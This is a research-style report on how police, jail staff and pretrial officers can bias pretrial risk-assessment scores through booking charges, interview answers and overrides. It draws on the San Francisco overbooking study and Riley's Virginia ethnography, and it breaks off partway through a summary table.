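# How officials bias automated risk scores through the facts they enter and the results they override

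## How a risk score is made and where people can change it

A risk assessment tool in criminal justice is a scoring form that converts facts about a person into an estimate of what that person may do or suffer next. Courts use these tools after an arrest to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Probation services use them to decide how closely to supervise someone, and police forces use them to judge which victims of domestic abuse are likely to be attacked again. In each setting, officials fill in the form and decide what to do with the result, so their judgement, including any prejudice, sympathy or haste, can affect both steps. In this report, an operator is anyone who enters the facts, passes on the result or uses it to make a decision, and an item is any question or fact that can earn points.

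Most of these tools are short weighted checklists that don't learn from new cases. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool used across the United States, has nine items. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers chose them by analysing 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. On the scale for new crime, a pending charge adds 3 points, a past sentence to jail or prison adds 2, and an age of 22 or under adds 2. The designers based the weights on odds ratios from a logistic regression, which measure how strongly each fact was associated with the outcome in past cases, and then simplified them for easier scoring, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). The points then stay the same until someone revises the form.

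The best-known risk score that isn't short is COMPAS, a commercial tool that combines 137 variables from a questionnaire using a formula its maker keeps secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, point out that even COMPAS is not a product of modern machine learning. They argue for simple public formulas because anyone can check the sum, and they are probably right about that. But when the formula is public, an officer who fills in the form every day soon learns how much each answer changes the score.

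### From arrest to decision

A risk score starts with an event that somebody has to describe in legal terms. In San Francisco, the officer who brings an arrested person to jail specifies the booking charges with almost no oversight, and the PSA uses those charges before a prosecutor has reviewed them (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020, *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*).

Clerks and state record offices then turn events into an official record, which is often incomplete. Goggins and DeBacco (2024), in *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*, asked the administrators of state repositories what share of arrests from the past five years had a final outcome on file. The average was 65%, with New Jersey at 96% and Mississippi at 6%. Twenty-seven states reported a combined backlog of more than 4.2 million court outcomes that had not been entered. Missing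 outcomes can lower or raise a risk score. A conviction missing from the file adds no points, while a dismissed case may still look open and count as a pending charge.

Next an operator turns the record into answers. This takes interpretation even for the PSA, whose operators may use only official records, not what the person tells them. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), from APPR, the organisation that publishes guidance on the tool, has pages of questions and answers about how to score particular cases. Missing court because of a hospital stay still counts as a failure to appear. A warrant doesn't count if the judge withdraws it on the day it is issued, but it does if the judge withdraws it the next day. Somebody who misses one morning in court when two of their cases are listed has two failures to appear, which add 4 points on the 7-point failure-to-appear scale instead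 of the 2 for a single failure. Virginia's rules for its own tool appear to treat the same missed morning as one failure.

That tool is the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, which all 35 of the state's pretrial agencies use. Its eight items draw on an interview as well as records, unlike the PSA's. The instruction manual, Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), defines employment as regular work of at least 20 hours a week, but full-time study, caring for a dependant and retirement also count. The manual lists six possible indications of a history of drug abuse, from past treatment to an admission in the interview, and lets the officer base the decision on "any one or a combination" of them.

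The interview usually takes place in jail, and jail staff decide in practice whether it happens. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, spoke to 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and visited eight jurisdictions. Pretrial officers in one of them suspected that jail staff were reporting that defendants had refused interviews they were never offered, to avoid having to arrange them. Without an interview there is no score, and a judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant would not cooperate, so jail staff can change the outcome without filling in any of the form.

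Once the answers are in, Virginia's software adds up the points. A current felony charge for drugs, theft or fraud adds 3. Active supervision, a pending charge, a criminal record and a history of drug abuse add 2 each. Repeated failures to appear, repeated violent convictions and unemployment add 1 each, for a maximum of 14. The software converts the total into one of six risk levels, then looks up the level and the current charge in a table called a decision-making framework to find a recommendation. For someone facing a violent felony or firearm charge, 4 points lead to a recommendation of release with weekly meetings and 5 points lead to one of detention, so the cut-off is between 4 and 5. For a non-violent felony, it is between 10 and 11. Where to set the cut-off is a policy choice, which the PSA leaves to each locality. In *How the PSA Works*, APPR asks every jurisdiction to write its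 own table before it starts using the PSA.

The pretrial officer then enters their own recommendation, which may differ from the one in the table, and the judge decides.

### The sum and what it hides

The arithmetic fits on one line:

S = Σ wᵢx̃ᵢ, with x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + eᵢ + mᵢ

S is the score and wᵢ is the number of points for item i. The recorded answer x̃ᵢ, which is 1 or 0 for a yes/no item, is the sum of the true value xᵢ, any honest error eᵢ, and any manipulation mᵢ, a change the operator makes to move the result. When an officer records 0 for a defendant who has a past failure to appear (x = 1), e is −1 if the officer overlooked it, and m is −1 if the officer left it out to get the defendant released.

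A supervisor normally sees only the recorded answers, x̃, and the recorded score, S. Checking that the answers add up to the score is easy, and such checks nearly always succeed. When Lum and her co-authors rebuilt the rule-based steps of the PSA in code and ran San Francisco cases through it, their version matched the original violence flag in 99.3% of cases. A match like that shows that the sums are right but not whether the answers were true, because any x̃, true or not, produces a consistent S. Recovering xᵢ requires re-scoring, in which someone independently scores the case again from the source material.

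The belief that m is zero on every item is the honest-input assumption. It is weaker than a belief that the form is accurate, since it leaves room for slips, and people who worry a good deal about typing errors often hold it without noticing. The difference matters for what happens over many cases. Random slips in both directions partly cancel out. Manipulation has a direction, and it pays only where a changed answer would carry the case across a cut-off, so one would expect it to collect there. (Honest errors can have a direction too, if for instance one county's convictions never reach the state file.)

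A 2017 San Francisco case shows how readily people can trust a completed form. Staff preparing the PSA for a 19-year-old man jailed on a gun charge missed his earlier incarceration in another county. ABC7 News reported that the staff answered "no" to the ninth question when the right answer was "yes". The correct answer would have added 2 points, and KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* reported that these would have moved him from conditional release to no release. The prosecutor told the court that he had reviewed the assessment and that it seemed to include everything in his file. The judge released the man, and police accused him of a killing five days later. In the notation above, e was −1 on one item, and m was 0 because nobody has suggested that the mistake was deliberate. A deliberate error would have produced the same form. The head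 of the agency that prepared the score said that such forms reach the court in a packet with the criminal history, so the court probably had the information it needed to catch the error.

Manipulation also disturbs calibration, the match between a score and how often the predicted outcome occurs among people with that score. Suppose officers regularly change 5s to 4s. The people with a recorded 4 now include some whose true score is 5, so the predicted outcome will probably occur more often in that group than the designers' data suggested, unless the officers were good at identifying lower-risk people. An analyst would see that the tool predicts badly and might well conclude that its weights are wrong.

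### A five-item example

As an example, an invented tool has five yes/no items and a maximum score of 9 points. A score of 0 to 4 produces a recommendation to release the defendant, and a score of 5 to 9 produces a recommendation to detain. The defendant in this example has failed to appear in court once, has a history of drug use, and does part-time work that may or may not count as a job.

| Item | Points if yes | Part-time work does not count | Part-time work counts |
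|---|---|---|---|
| Pending charge | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Past failure to appear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drug history | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Violent conviction | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unemployed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Recommendation | | Detain | Release |

Changing the answer on unemployment reverses the recommendation, even though that item carries half the points of any other. With these points and this cut-off, the tool recommends detention exactly when any three or more of the five answers are "yes". Each item, including unemployment, is therefore decisive in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of the other four answers. The points on a scoring sheet can thus be a poor guide to which answers are worth changing.

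Virginia's real form can produce the same reversal. A defendant with an old conviction (2 points), a history of drug abuse (2) and no job (1) scores 5, and on a firearm charge the recommendation is detention. If the officer records a job, the score drops to 4 and the recommendation changes to release.

Suppose two officers each handle a defendant like the one in the table, and one defendant goes home while the other stays in jail. There are at least four possible explanations.

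The definition may be vague. If the manual does not specify whether part-time work counts as employment, two honest and careful officers can still disagree. Officers within a single Virginia agency do disagree about what counts as employment. In such cases the formula is slightly too simple, because there is no single true xᵢ from which the answer can differ.

Two officers may reach different answers about the same defendant because they interviewed him differently. One asks "Do you have a job?", and the defendant, who is paid in cash at a cousin's garage, says no. The other asks how he spends his week and learns that he does 25 hours of regular work. Both apply the same rule, but the first officer has less information, so the difference is an honest error.

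In input manipulation, by contrast, the officer knows that the work comes to ten hours a week and that the rule requires 20, but records a job anyway because the score would otherwise be 5. One pretrial officer told Riley about changing answers to see where a borderline case falls.

In an open override, the officer records the defendant as unemployed, leaves the score at 5, and still recommends release. Override here means departing from the tool's risk level or recommendation after the score has been produced. (Riley also uses the word for changes to the inputs.) Virginia's software flags the mismatch and prompts the officer for a reason, so a reviewer can count these cases and read the explanations.

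All four cases look the same in a table of who went home. A table of recorded answers distinguishes the override, but the other three cases still show the same "no" under "unemployed" and the same score of 4. Researchers can compare forms from different officers to measure a scorer effect, the part of the variation in answers or scores that is associated with who filled in the form. Vague rules, uneven interviewing and manipulation all contribute to it, so a large scorer effect is not by itself evidence that anyone cheated.

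### Harsh, lenient and biased

Officials can manipulate a score upward or downward, and their motive is hard to infer from the direction. An officer may add a drug history to keep someone in jail, either out of dislike or out of a sincere fear that the person will overdose at home. A higher score is also not always harmful. One American child welfare assessment also determines how much money foster parents receive, and *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes caseworkers who changed scores so that foster parents would get more.

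Manipulation amounts to group bias only when the changes fall unequally on people in different groups whose true answers are the same. An officer who counts every odd job as employment, for everyone, breaks the rule and makes the tool more lenient, but treats comparable people alike. Similarly, overrides are selective when officials use them more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for comparable people in another.

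Unequal manipulation is the harder of the two to detect. Suppose two groups each have 100 defendants, all with a true score of 5 on the invented tool and odd jobs that don't meet the rule. Officers record a job for 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second, which lowers their scores to 4 and gets them released. A reviewer who sorts the files by recorded score will find that, in both groups, everyone with a 4 was released, everyone with a 5 was jailed, and there were no overrides.

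## Police charges that raise a pretrial score

The current charge on San Francisco's PSA comes from the jail booking, so a police officer can raise a defendant's recommendation without seeing the risk form. If the officer overstates the charge, staff still fill in the PSA correctly, and anyone who re-scores the case from the same booking record will get the same answer. Lum and colleagues use "overbooking" to describe charges that are higher than the facts may warrant. In one of their examples, a person is arrested with one illegal gun and the officer books them on charges for three.

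### How the charge enters the recommendation

The PSA turns its nine items into three results. Two are scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. These scores depend on age, pending charges, convictions, missed court dates and past incarceration, but not on the current charge. The third is the violence flag, a yes/no warning that the person is more likely than others to be arrested for a violent offence.

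The current charge strongly affects the flag. In *PSA Scoring Grids*, published by the American criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL, a violent current charge adds 2 points, or 3 if the person is under 21. A pending charge adds 1 point, as does having any past conviction. Having one or two past violent convictions adds another point, and having three or more adds 2. Skog and Lacoe's *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, a 2021 California Policy Lab study, puts the cut-off at 4 points. A person whose current charge is not violent can reach 4 only with a pending charge and at least three past violent convictions. If the current charge is violent, a 30-year-old with no pending case reaches 4 with a single old assault conviction, which counts both as a conviction and as a violent one.

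San Francisco's decision-making framework used a matrix to convert the two six-point scores into one of four levels: release with court reminders only, release with two phone calls a week, "assertive case management" with four contacts a week, or a recommendation not to release. The framework then used the booking charge again, which could change that level in several ways.

| Booking charge | Effect |
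|---|---|
| On the exclusion list, such as robbery, felony domestic violence or escape | Release not recommended |
| Violent, for a person with the violence flag | Release not recommended |
| On the "bump-up" list, such as arson, misdemeanour domestic violence or use of a weapon | One level higher |
| Any felony or violent misdemeanour, for a person scoring 5 for missing court and 4 for new arrest | Release not recommended, instead of assertive case management |

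A flagged person whose charge was not violent also moved up one level. One extra charge could therefore determine the recommendation for the 30-year-old above. California's list of violent offences for the PSA includes battery against a police officer, which is a misdemeanour. If the officer adds it to a minor theft charge after a scuffle, the flag appears, the charge counts as violent, and the framework recommends against release whatever the two scores are. If the officer books only the theft, the recommendation comes from the matrix alone.

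The exclusions and bump-ups do not come from data on reoffending. In slides for a conference talk on the study, Lum and colleagues label the three predictions "based on statistical models" and the charge rules "based on politics". They worry that a judge who sees a stricter recommendation will take it as a sign of higher measured risk, when it may only reflect the local policy on that charge.

### The San Francisco recalculation

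Lum and her co-authors studied how often charges that did not end in conviction had made the recommendation stricter. They obtained 2,450 scans of clients' assessments that the public defender's office had saved during the pilot, from mid-2016 to mid-2017, and had them typed into a spreadsheet. They removed incomplete records and duplicates, matched the rest to court data by person, arrest date and charge, and ended with 1,916 records. The losses they list would leave 1,936, so one of the figures is probably wrong. The results cover the 88.3% of records in which every charge had been settled.

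For each case, the researchers ran their reconstruction of the framework twice, once with all the booking charges and once with only the charges from that arrest that ended in a conviction. They kept the two six-point scores fixed because the current charge does not affect them. They compared the two runs with each other rather than with the original forms because staff had not always applied the rules consistently. The reconstruction matched 97.4% of the original final recommendations. Nearly all the mismatches fell in the one cell of the matrix where any felony was supposed to raise the level, but where some staff had apparently counted only violent felonies.

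The paper illustrates the matrix with a defendant who scores 2 for missing court and 3 for new arrest, which leads to release with court reminders only. Suppose he has no violence flag, and police book him for felony domestic violence but he is convicted of misdemeanour domestic violence. In the first calculation, the felony is an exclusion charge, so the recommendation is against release. In the second, the misdemeanour is a bump-up charge, so he moves up one level, to release with two phone calls a week. The study would count this as a case where an unsupported charge raised the recommendation.

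The same reduction in charges can also leave the recommendation unchanged. In another of the paper's examples, the defendant is again booked on an exclusion charge and convicted of a bump-up charge, and the scores already lead to assertive case management. The bump-up charge raises that by one level, to a recommendation against release, which is also what the exclusion charge produces.

The booking charges triggered an exclusion in 29.4% of all settled cases, and the conviction charges did so in 8.7%. The average recommendation was 3.0 with the booking charges and 2.5 with the conviction charges, on a scale from 1 (lightest supervision) to 4 (no release). The table shows the percentage of cases in which each result was higher with the booking charges.

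| Result | All | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 20.9 | 24.5 | 18.1 |
| Bump-up | 17.0 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Violence flag | 10.9 | 14.5 | 8.2 |
| Final recommendation | 27.4 | 27.2 | 27.5 |

The researchers used only two racial categories because the court data were too inconsistent for more. On average, people whom the courts had recorded as Hispanic at least once appeared as white in 36% of their records.

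Black defendants received unsupported exclusions and flags more often, yet the final recommendations rose equally often in both groups. This is because Black defendants were more likely to start at one of the top two levels, where an extra exclusion often changes nothing, as in the second example. The equal figures in the bottom row are therefore poor evidence that the police treated both groups equally. They also depend on San Francisco's matrix. Lum and her co-authors point out that if a city made its matrix more lenient, fewer people would start near the top, which could expose a racial gap that the old matrix had hidden.

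### How much of the 27% is overcharging

The 27.4% figure is sound for the narrow question it addresses, but it doesn't estimate how often police inflate charges, and the true rate could be much lower. An officer needs only probable cause to make an arrest, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so some charges would fail to end in conviction even if every officer booked honestly. A witness may stop cooperating, or a jury may acquit someone who did what the police alleged.

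Plea bargains are a bigger problem for the inference. A prosecutor may drop a charge that could have been proved in return for a guilty plea to a lesser one. Sometimes a defendant with two open cases pleads guilty in one, and the prosecutor drops the other. The study then treats the arrest in the dropped case as though it had involved no serious charge. The numbers fell when the researchers removed cases of this kind, but they don't report by how much, only that the results were "qualitatively" the same.

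Earlier figures in the slides show that the result does not come mainly from cases that ended without a conviction. Among cases that ended in a conviction, exclusions applied in 35% based on the booking charges and 14% based on the conviction charges. That 21-point gap is close to the 23-point gap for all cases in the same table. The conviction cases still include plea bargains.

The study may also understate the problem. Prosecutors often file the charges that police booked, and plea bargaining starts from those charges, so an inflated charge can lead to an inflated conviction. Lum and her co-authors also cite several studies in which pretrial detention led people to plead guilty when they otherwise would not have been convicted. If a judge follows a recommendation to detain, the recommendation may help produce a conviction that later seems to justify it.

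The charges that prosecutors filed might have been a better benchmark. Prosecutors usually decide on these about 48 hours after booking, on evidence much closer to what the officer had, and the researchers' court data included them. Comparing booked charges with filed charges would have separated those that prosecutors rejected in an early review from those dropped months later in a plea bargain.

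Another argument for using booking charges is that they help predict new violent arrests. Skog and Lacoe followed 9,881 cases in which San Francisco defendants were released between 2016 and 2019. Of those booked on a violent charge, 31% had a new violent arrest before their case ended, compared with 13% of the others. This supports giving the charge some weight in the violence flag, but it doesn't support the exclusion list, which also applies to people without the flag. The study also did not separate violent charges that held up in court from those that did not, and it measured new arrests, which are police decisions too.

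A 2026 dispute over SF Pretrial, the nonprofit that completed the city's assessments, showed how much that choice of outcome matters. Official figures showed that 94% of its clients had no new charges in 2025, counting only charges that reached arraignment. San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) counted arrests instead and put the success rate at 69.5%. Part of the gap probably comes from the court's assumption that every client stayed under supervision until the case closed, but the court also noted that not all bookings lead to filed charges.

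The San Francisco study provides almost no evidence about whether officers overbooked in order to raise scores. The researchers did not compare individual booking officers, and they had no assessments from before the PSA was introduced, so they could not tell whether charges became more serious once a score depended on them. The pilot was also the tool's first year in the city, when officers may not have known which charges were on the lists. Overbooking also has motives that predate the tool, such as caution or leverage in bargaining. Lum and her co-authors describe gaming only as a possibility. They suggest tracking the ratio of higher to lower charges for similar conduct, over time and by group, and checking whether particular officers' bookings regularly raise the recommendation.

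Chesa Boudin, who co-wrote the paper, had worked for the public defender's office, which supplied the files. HRDAG (2020), the research group that employed his co-authors, announced that he was the city's newly elected district attorney by the time the paper appeared. A defence lawyer has reasons to see charges as inflated, but Boudin could hardly have influenced the calculations, because the outcomes came from court databases and the framework's rules are mechanical. He could have influenced the choice of conviction as the benchmark, which the paper discusses openly. In January 2020 the San Francisco District Attorney's Office, by then under Boudin, instructed prosecutors in its policy *Pretrial Detention and Release Conditions* (2020) to consider incident reports alongside the PSA. Prosecutors following the policy would at least consider the officer's account of the facts as well as the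 charge the officer chose.

### Which offences count as violent

The effect of a booking charge also depends on which offences the jurisdiction lists as violent. APPR defines an offence as violent if a person causes or attempts to cause physical injury through force or violence against another person, but each jurisdiction decides which sections of its criminal code fit that definition. A single listed charge is enough for a booking to count as violent, even if that charge is a misdemeanour booked alongside a more serious non-violent felony.

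California's list has more than 200 charge codes. Skog and Lacoe note that it is broader than the state penal code's definition of violence and includes misdemeanour battery, for example. It also includes gross vehicular manslaughter while intoxicated, although APPR's manual says that offences of negligence and recklessness usually don't count. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but each changes which defendants get the flag.

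Coding is even looser in other places. A pretrial manager in a rural county told Riley that some counties in her state received finished PSA scores from the state, others received the values of the items, and others worked from raw data with little guidance. The state agency had told them all to use the software's fields in whatever way made most sense to them. Two people with identical records and charges could therefore get different flags in different counties, even if no official was prejudiced or dishonest.

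San Francisco's bump-up list had the same weakness on a smaller scale. It covered charges that "involved the use of a weapon", and staff disagreed about whether that included brandishing an imitation firearm or carrying a loaded firearm.

### Changes since the pilot

Nobody appears to have repeated the conviction-charge recalculation elsewhere. The closest result comes from Skog and Lacoe, who found that the charge rules changed the recommendation for 26% of people released before trial and 33% of those detained throughout. These figures count every change the charge rules made, including changes based on charges later proved in court, so they do not replicate the 27.4%.

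The exclusion list began with 12 groups of offences. The city added possession of a firearm by a prohibited person and certain assaults in September 2017, then five more firearm charges in July 2019. Each addition gave the officer's choice of charge more influence. The PSA's developer, now called Arnold Ventures, however, stopped recommending the four-step framework. The replacement matrix has no "release not recommended" option, and charge-based increases remain only as optional local guidance. San Francisco still used the old framework when Skog and Lacoe wrote.

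APPR's 2022 manual also tells staff to update the violence items if a prosecutor changes the charge, but the correction may come too late. Under a federal judgment, *Buffin et al v. City and County of San Francisco et al* (2019), the assessment must reach the court within 8 hours of booking for many people arrested without a warrant, and the sheriff must release them at 18 hours if the court has not decided. Assessments use booking charges because waiting for prosecutors would keep everyone in jail longer. These deadlines don't apply to people booked on offences that the penal code lists as serious, so an officer who books someone on a listed offence can delay their release before any score exists.

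In May 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) announced that the Adult Probation Department would take over the PSA from SF Pretrial, citing inaccurate progress reports and missing financial records. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reported in *S.F.’s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn’t ready* that by September the nonprofit had mostly stopped taking new clients and its replacement was not ready.

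The dispute produced a rare figure on the forms' accuracy. The sheriff's office had checked 22 of the 8,134 assessments completed in 2025 and judged them 98% accurate. That figure probably counts individual answers, since no whole number of forms out of 22 makes 98%. The court reasonably objected that the sample was far too small. Even a larger sample would not have detected overbooking, because under the manual, the booking charge is the correct answer until a prosecutor changes it.

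## Pretrial officers who adjust answers and recommendations

A pretrial officer has more ways to change a recommendation than the police officer who books the charge, because she interviews the defendant, interprets the answers, sees the result and then writes to the judge about it. Riley's ethnography is the fullest account of how officers use these opportunities. It is based on what people told her and what she saw, and contains almost no counts.

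She first interviewed 26 supervisors and data analysts in 11 states over Zoom. Most worked in places that had won MacArthur Foundation grants to reduce their jail populations, and the rest came through referrals. Practices varied widely even between places with the same tool, so she chose Virginia for a second round of interviews because the tool, the software and the supervising department were the same across the state. She contacted all 35 of Virginia's pretrial agencies and reached workers in 22. She interviewed 48 people in the state: 29 pretrial officers and supervisors, 16 public defenders, a judge, a state employee and a bail fund activist. On her site visits, she shadowed officers, attended bail hearings and went into two jails.

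### How much two answers can change

Only two of the eight items on the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument depend largely on the interview: unemployment (1 point) and a history of drug abuse (2 points). The state's decision-making framework, the Praxis, also uses the current charge, so booking decisions like those in San Francisco can affect its results.

The table combines the Praxis with outcome figures from Rose's *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview* (2018). The figures cover 14,383 cases that pretrial agencies supervised in 2013 and 2014. "Any failure" means a missed court date, a new arrest or a breach of release conditions.

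| Risk level | Score | Share of cases | Any failure | New arrest | Charges with a recommendation to detain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2 | 22% | 6.1% | 2.2% | None |
| 2 | 3–4 | 23% | 9.8% | 3.6% | None |
| 3 | 5–6 | 23% | 14.9% | 5.4% | Violent felony or firearm |
| 4 | 7–8 | 19% | 21.4% | 8.1% | Violent felony or firearm |
| 5 | 9–10 | 10% | 29.3% | 9.6% | Those above and violent misdemeanours |
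| 6 | 11–14 | 3% | 37.1% | 14.2% | All |

When a defendant is charged with a violent felony or firearm offense and has 2, 3 or 4 points from the other six items, the officer's answers about work and drugs can determine whether the score reaches the cut-off for detention. For a defendant charged with theft, those two answers could lead to a recommendation to detain only if the other items added up to 8 to 10 points, which is rare. The answers can still affect supervision, since going from 4 points to 5 on a non-violent felony adds a monthly meeting to the court reminders.

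The software offers some protection against inaccurate answers about past convictions and missed court dates. Officers also enter details of these separately for research, and the screen checks those details against the scored answers, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services. Officers enter employment and drug history only once, so the software has no second entry to check those answers against.

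### Interviews that never happen

Jail staff can prevent an interview even without falsely reporting a refusal. Some asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the pretrial agency without explaining what the interview was for. Pretrial officers told Riley that this discouraged defendants from agreeing. One pretrial manager raised the missing interviews with his sheriff but concluded that little could be done. The sheriff's office was a long way from the jail, so nobody was there to hear what staff told defendants.

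Pretrial officers can also decide not to interview a defendant they think is too intoxicated or hostile, and a prosecutor may later cite that judgement as a reason for detention. The software has a menu of reasons for a missing assessment, including the defendant's behaviour, intoxication and refusal, and an invented refusal looks the same there as a real one.

Before three agencies switched to the PSA, which needs no interview, they did not assess everyone who was eligible. In the year to June 2025, they assessed nearly everyone, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025). The report doesn't break down the earlier missed assessments by cause, so false refusals may account for many of them or hardly any.

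### What counts as a job or a drug history

One Virginia officer told Riley that he gave credit for 20 hours of work a week and did not care whether the defendant paid tax on the income. He thought the item was meant to measure whether people had structure in their time. Another officer in the same agency told her that the threshold was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count.

The manual's threshold is 20 hours, so the second officer was wrong about the hours. He may have been partly right about odd jobs, since the work has to be regular. A defendant who works 25 steady hours a week for cash would get the unemployment point from him but not from his colleague. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Minimum Standards for Pretrial Services* (2017) require every agency to have a procedure for verifying employment. A call to the employer could establish the hours, but it wouldn't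 help if the officer applied the wrong threshold.

Officers differed even more in how they scored drug history. One looked for outside evidence, such as counselling, a drug conviction or a failed test under supervision. An officer in another jurisdiction relied entirely on conversation, and asked follow-up questions because "a while" without drugs could mean years to an officer and three days to someone with an addiction. A heavy user who had never been caught or treated would probably get no points from the first officer and 2 from the second.

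The manual had become somewhat less vague before Riley published. The definition she quotes matches the 2018 edition from the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, and repeated use of an illegal drug could be enough to meet it. The December 2021 edition refers to persistent and chronic use and excludes marijuana. It treats drug convictions as an indication only if there is more than one, not counting convictions for dealing. Past treatment still counts, however long ago it was.

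### Trying out answers near a cut-off

Those officers could reach their answers without knowing the score, but another described starting from the result. The officer told Riley about defendants close to the line between a recommendation for release and one against it: "I will go back and play with it". The officer would change the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. Usually it did not, which fits the high cut-offs for most charges. When it did, the officer sometimes kept the answer that helped the defendant, if it seemed legitimate.

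The officer may not have recorded anything they knew to be false. On a charitable reading, they were checking whether a doubtful item mattered before deciding how to answer it. But the answer then depends on the score. Suppose two defendants on firearm charges have the same irregular job, typically about 20 hours a week. One has 2 points from other items, so the officer records "unemployed". The other has 4, so the officer reconsiders and records a job. Their answers on employment differ because their criminal records differ, and the item no longer measures employment alone. The officer also makes this choice after meeting the defendant, so sympathy or prejudice can affect whose doubtful job seems legitimate.

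The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) requires answers to describe the defendant's situation at the time of arrest, but allows officers to correct answers that were wrong. One question concerns a defendant with no recorded drug history who tests positive a week into supervision and admits to ten years of use. The department replies that officers may fix obvious errors or omissions at intake but should be more cautious as time passes. A reviewer who found a changed answer would therefore need to know why it had changed.

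The reviewer might not find the change. The manual describes a button that calculates the risk level from the answers on the screen, but it doesn't mention a log of earlier answers. If a later bond hearing leads to a new recommendation, the department tells staff to overwrite the old one, because the software keeps only the latest. An analyst might have to rely on indirect signs, such as an unexpected number of scores just below a cut-off.

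### Overrides and the 15% limit

Officers can also openly disagree with the Praxis recommendation. Once it appears, the officer selects "release", "detain" or "no recommendation". The department wants a supervisor to approve each override, and it requires every agency to follow the Praxis in at least 85% of cases. A separate 85% rule covers supervision levels, which officers may raise or lower by only one step.

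Riley describes the 15% limit on overrides as applying to each officer, but the department's manual applies it to each agency as a whole. In an agency with five officers and equal caseloads, one officer could override 75% of the recommendations in their own cases if the other four never overrode any. Riley met an officer who overrode so often that the state questioned him about it. He was never punished, though he understood that someone checked his rate from time to time. An officer in a neighbouring jurisdiction believed that the tool worked best when staff used it as designed, so nobody should override it.

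Officers had been overriding the tool more often than the limit allowed. In a 2015 study that Rose summarises, officers with Praxis training followed its recommendations 80% of the time. An agency with that record would have to reduce its overrides by a quarter to comply. Some of its officers might come to agree with the tool more often, but others would have a reason to express their disagreement in a way that didn't count as an override.

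The limit also doesn't restrict whose recommendations officers override. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 recommendations a year, half of them for Black defendants, and may override 150. If every override changed a Black defendant's recommendation from release to detention, 30% of the agency's Black defendants would be affected, and the agency would still comply. There is no evidence that any Virginia agency has done this, but the 85% figure would not show it if one had.

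An override can also make the judge's record harder to interpret, because the software compares the court's decision with the officer's recommendation, not with the Praxis. If the Praxis recommends release, the officer recommends detention and the judge denies bail, the file records the judge as following the recommendation.

### Notes that persuade the judge

Virginia's form has a box for mitigating and aggravating considerations. The manual's examples are a defendant whose criminal record is 20 years old and one who has no drug history but has long abused alcohol. Both facts could reasonably matter to a judge, and the eight items miss them.

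An officer can also use the same box to argue against a recommendation while formally agreeing with it. If the Praxis recommends release, the officer can select "release", which counts towards the 85%, and then describe the defendant in a way that encourages the judge to detain them. Riley identifies these notes as a way around the 15% limit. A judge may also find a paragraph about a particular person more persuasive than a risk level, although Riley's study did not test that.

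Officials used similar methods where no formal override existed. One interviewee described a head of pretrial services who attended judges' meetings, brought the judges cake, and had her supervisors' written narratives added to the case files. The interviewee thought those narratives had no basis in science or good practice.

### Why officers intervene

Fear of blame was a common motive. One officer told Riley they would recommend against bond for anyone charged with rape, so the agency would not be responsible if the person was released and raped someone else. The officer said, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". Another officer never recommended bond for people charged with sexual offences against children. Those defendants often had no criminal record, but the officer worried about the "optics" of the charge.

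The tool's design makes this conflict likely. A felony charge for drugs, theft or fraud adds 3 points, while a rape charge adds none. A person charged with rape who has a job, no record and no drug history scores 0, and the Praxis recommends release with a meeting every other week. The low rate of new arrests at level 1 partly supports that recommendation, but the rate covers people on all kinds of charges and does not reflect how serious the new offences were, so an officer could reasonably think it leaves out something important.

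At one agency, prosecutors added to the pressure by making officers feel personally responsible for the tool's recommendations, mostly in domestic violence or child sexual abuse cases. The agency then began printing a disclaimer on every report, saying that the recommendation was automatic and did not represent anyone's professional opinion. The disclaimer protected the staff, but it may also have made judges take the recommendation less seriously for every defendant, even when the officer agreed with it.

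Other officers were afraid for the defendant. One described a homeless person who used heroin every day and had no family or friends. She thought the person would soon be back in jail or dead if released. The tool estimates the risk of missed court dates and arrests but not overdoses, so she was considering a risk it doesn't measure. Riley points out that another officer with the same concern might recommend release and drug counselling.

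Officers could also disagree with a recommendation for legal reasons. In 2018, agencies told the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services that they were reluctant to follow the Praxis when a state statute presumed detention unless the defendant could rebut it. The department replied that the Praxis did not account for the presumption and that its recommendations did not bind the court. Someone auditing overrides from that period could think an officer was being harsh when the officer was following the statute.

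Riley does not report anyone giving race as a reason, but few people would do so in an interview. Fear of blame could still produce unequal treatment if officers expected more outrage over some defendants than others.

### Riley's four attributes

Riley describes all these behaviours, including changes to the answers, by four attributes. Formality is how far rules, policies or conventions govern the behaviour. Traceability depends on whether a record of it exists and identifies the officer. Observability is who can see it, such as the judge or the public, and enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule. The table applies her definitions to the five routes in Virginia.

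| Route | Formality | Traceability | Observability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail staff don't offer the interview | Informal | A reason is on file, but not what staff told the defendant | The judge sees only that there is no score | The pretrial agency had no grounds to intervene |
| Officer uses a personal definition | Informal | The answer is on file, but not the definition | The judge sees only the answer | A 30-hour threshold breaks the rule; many readings of drug history do not |
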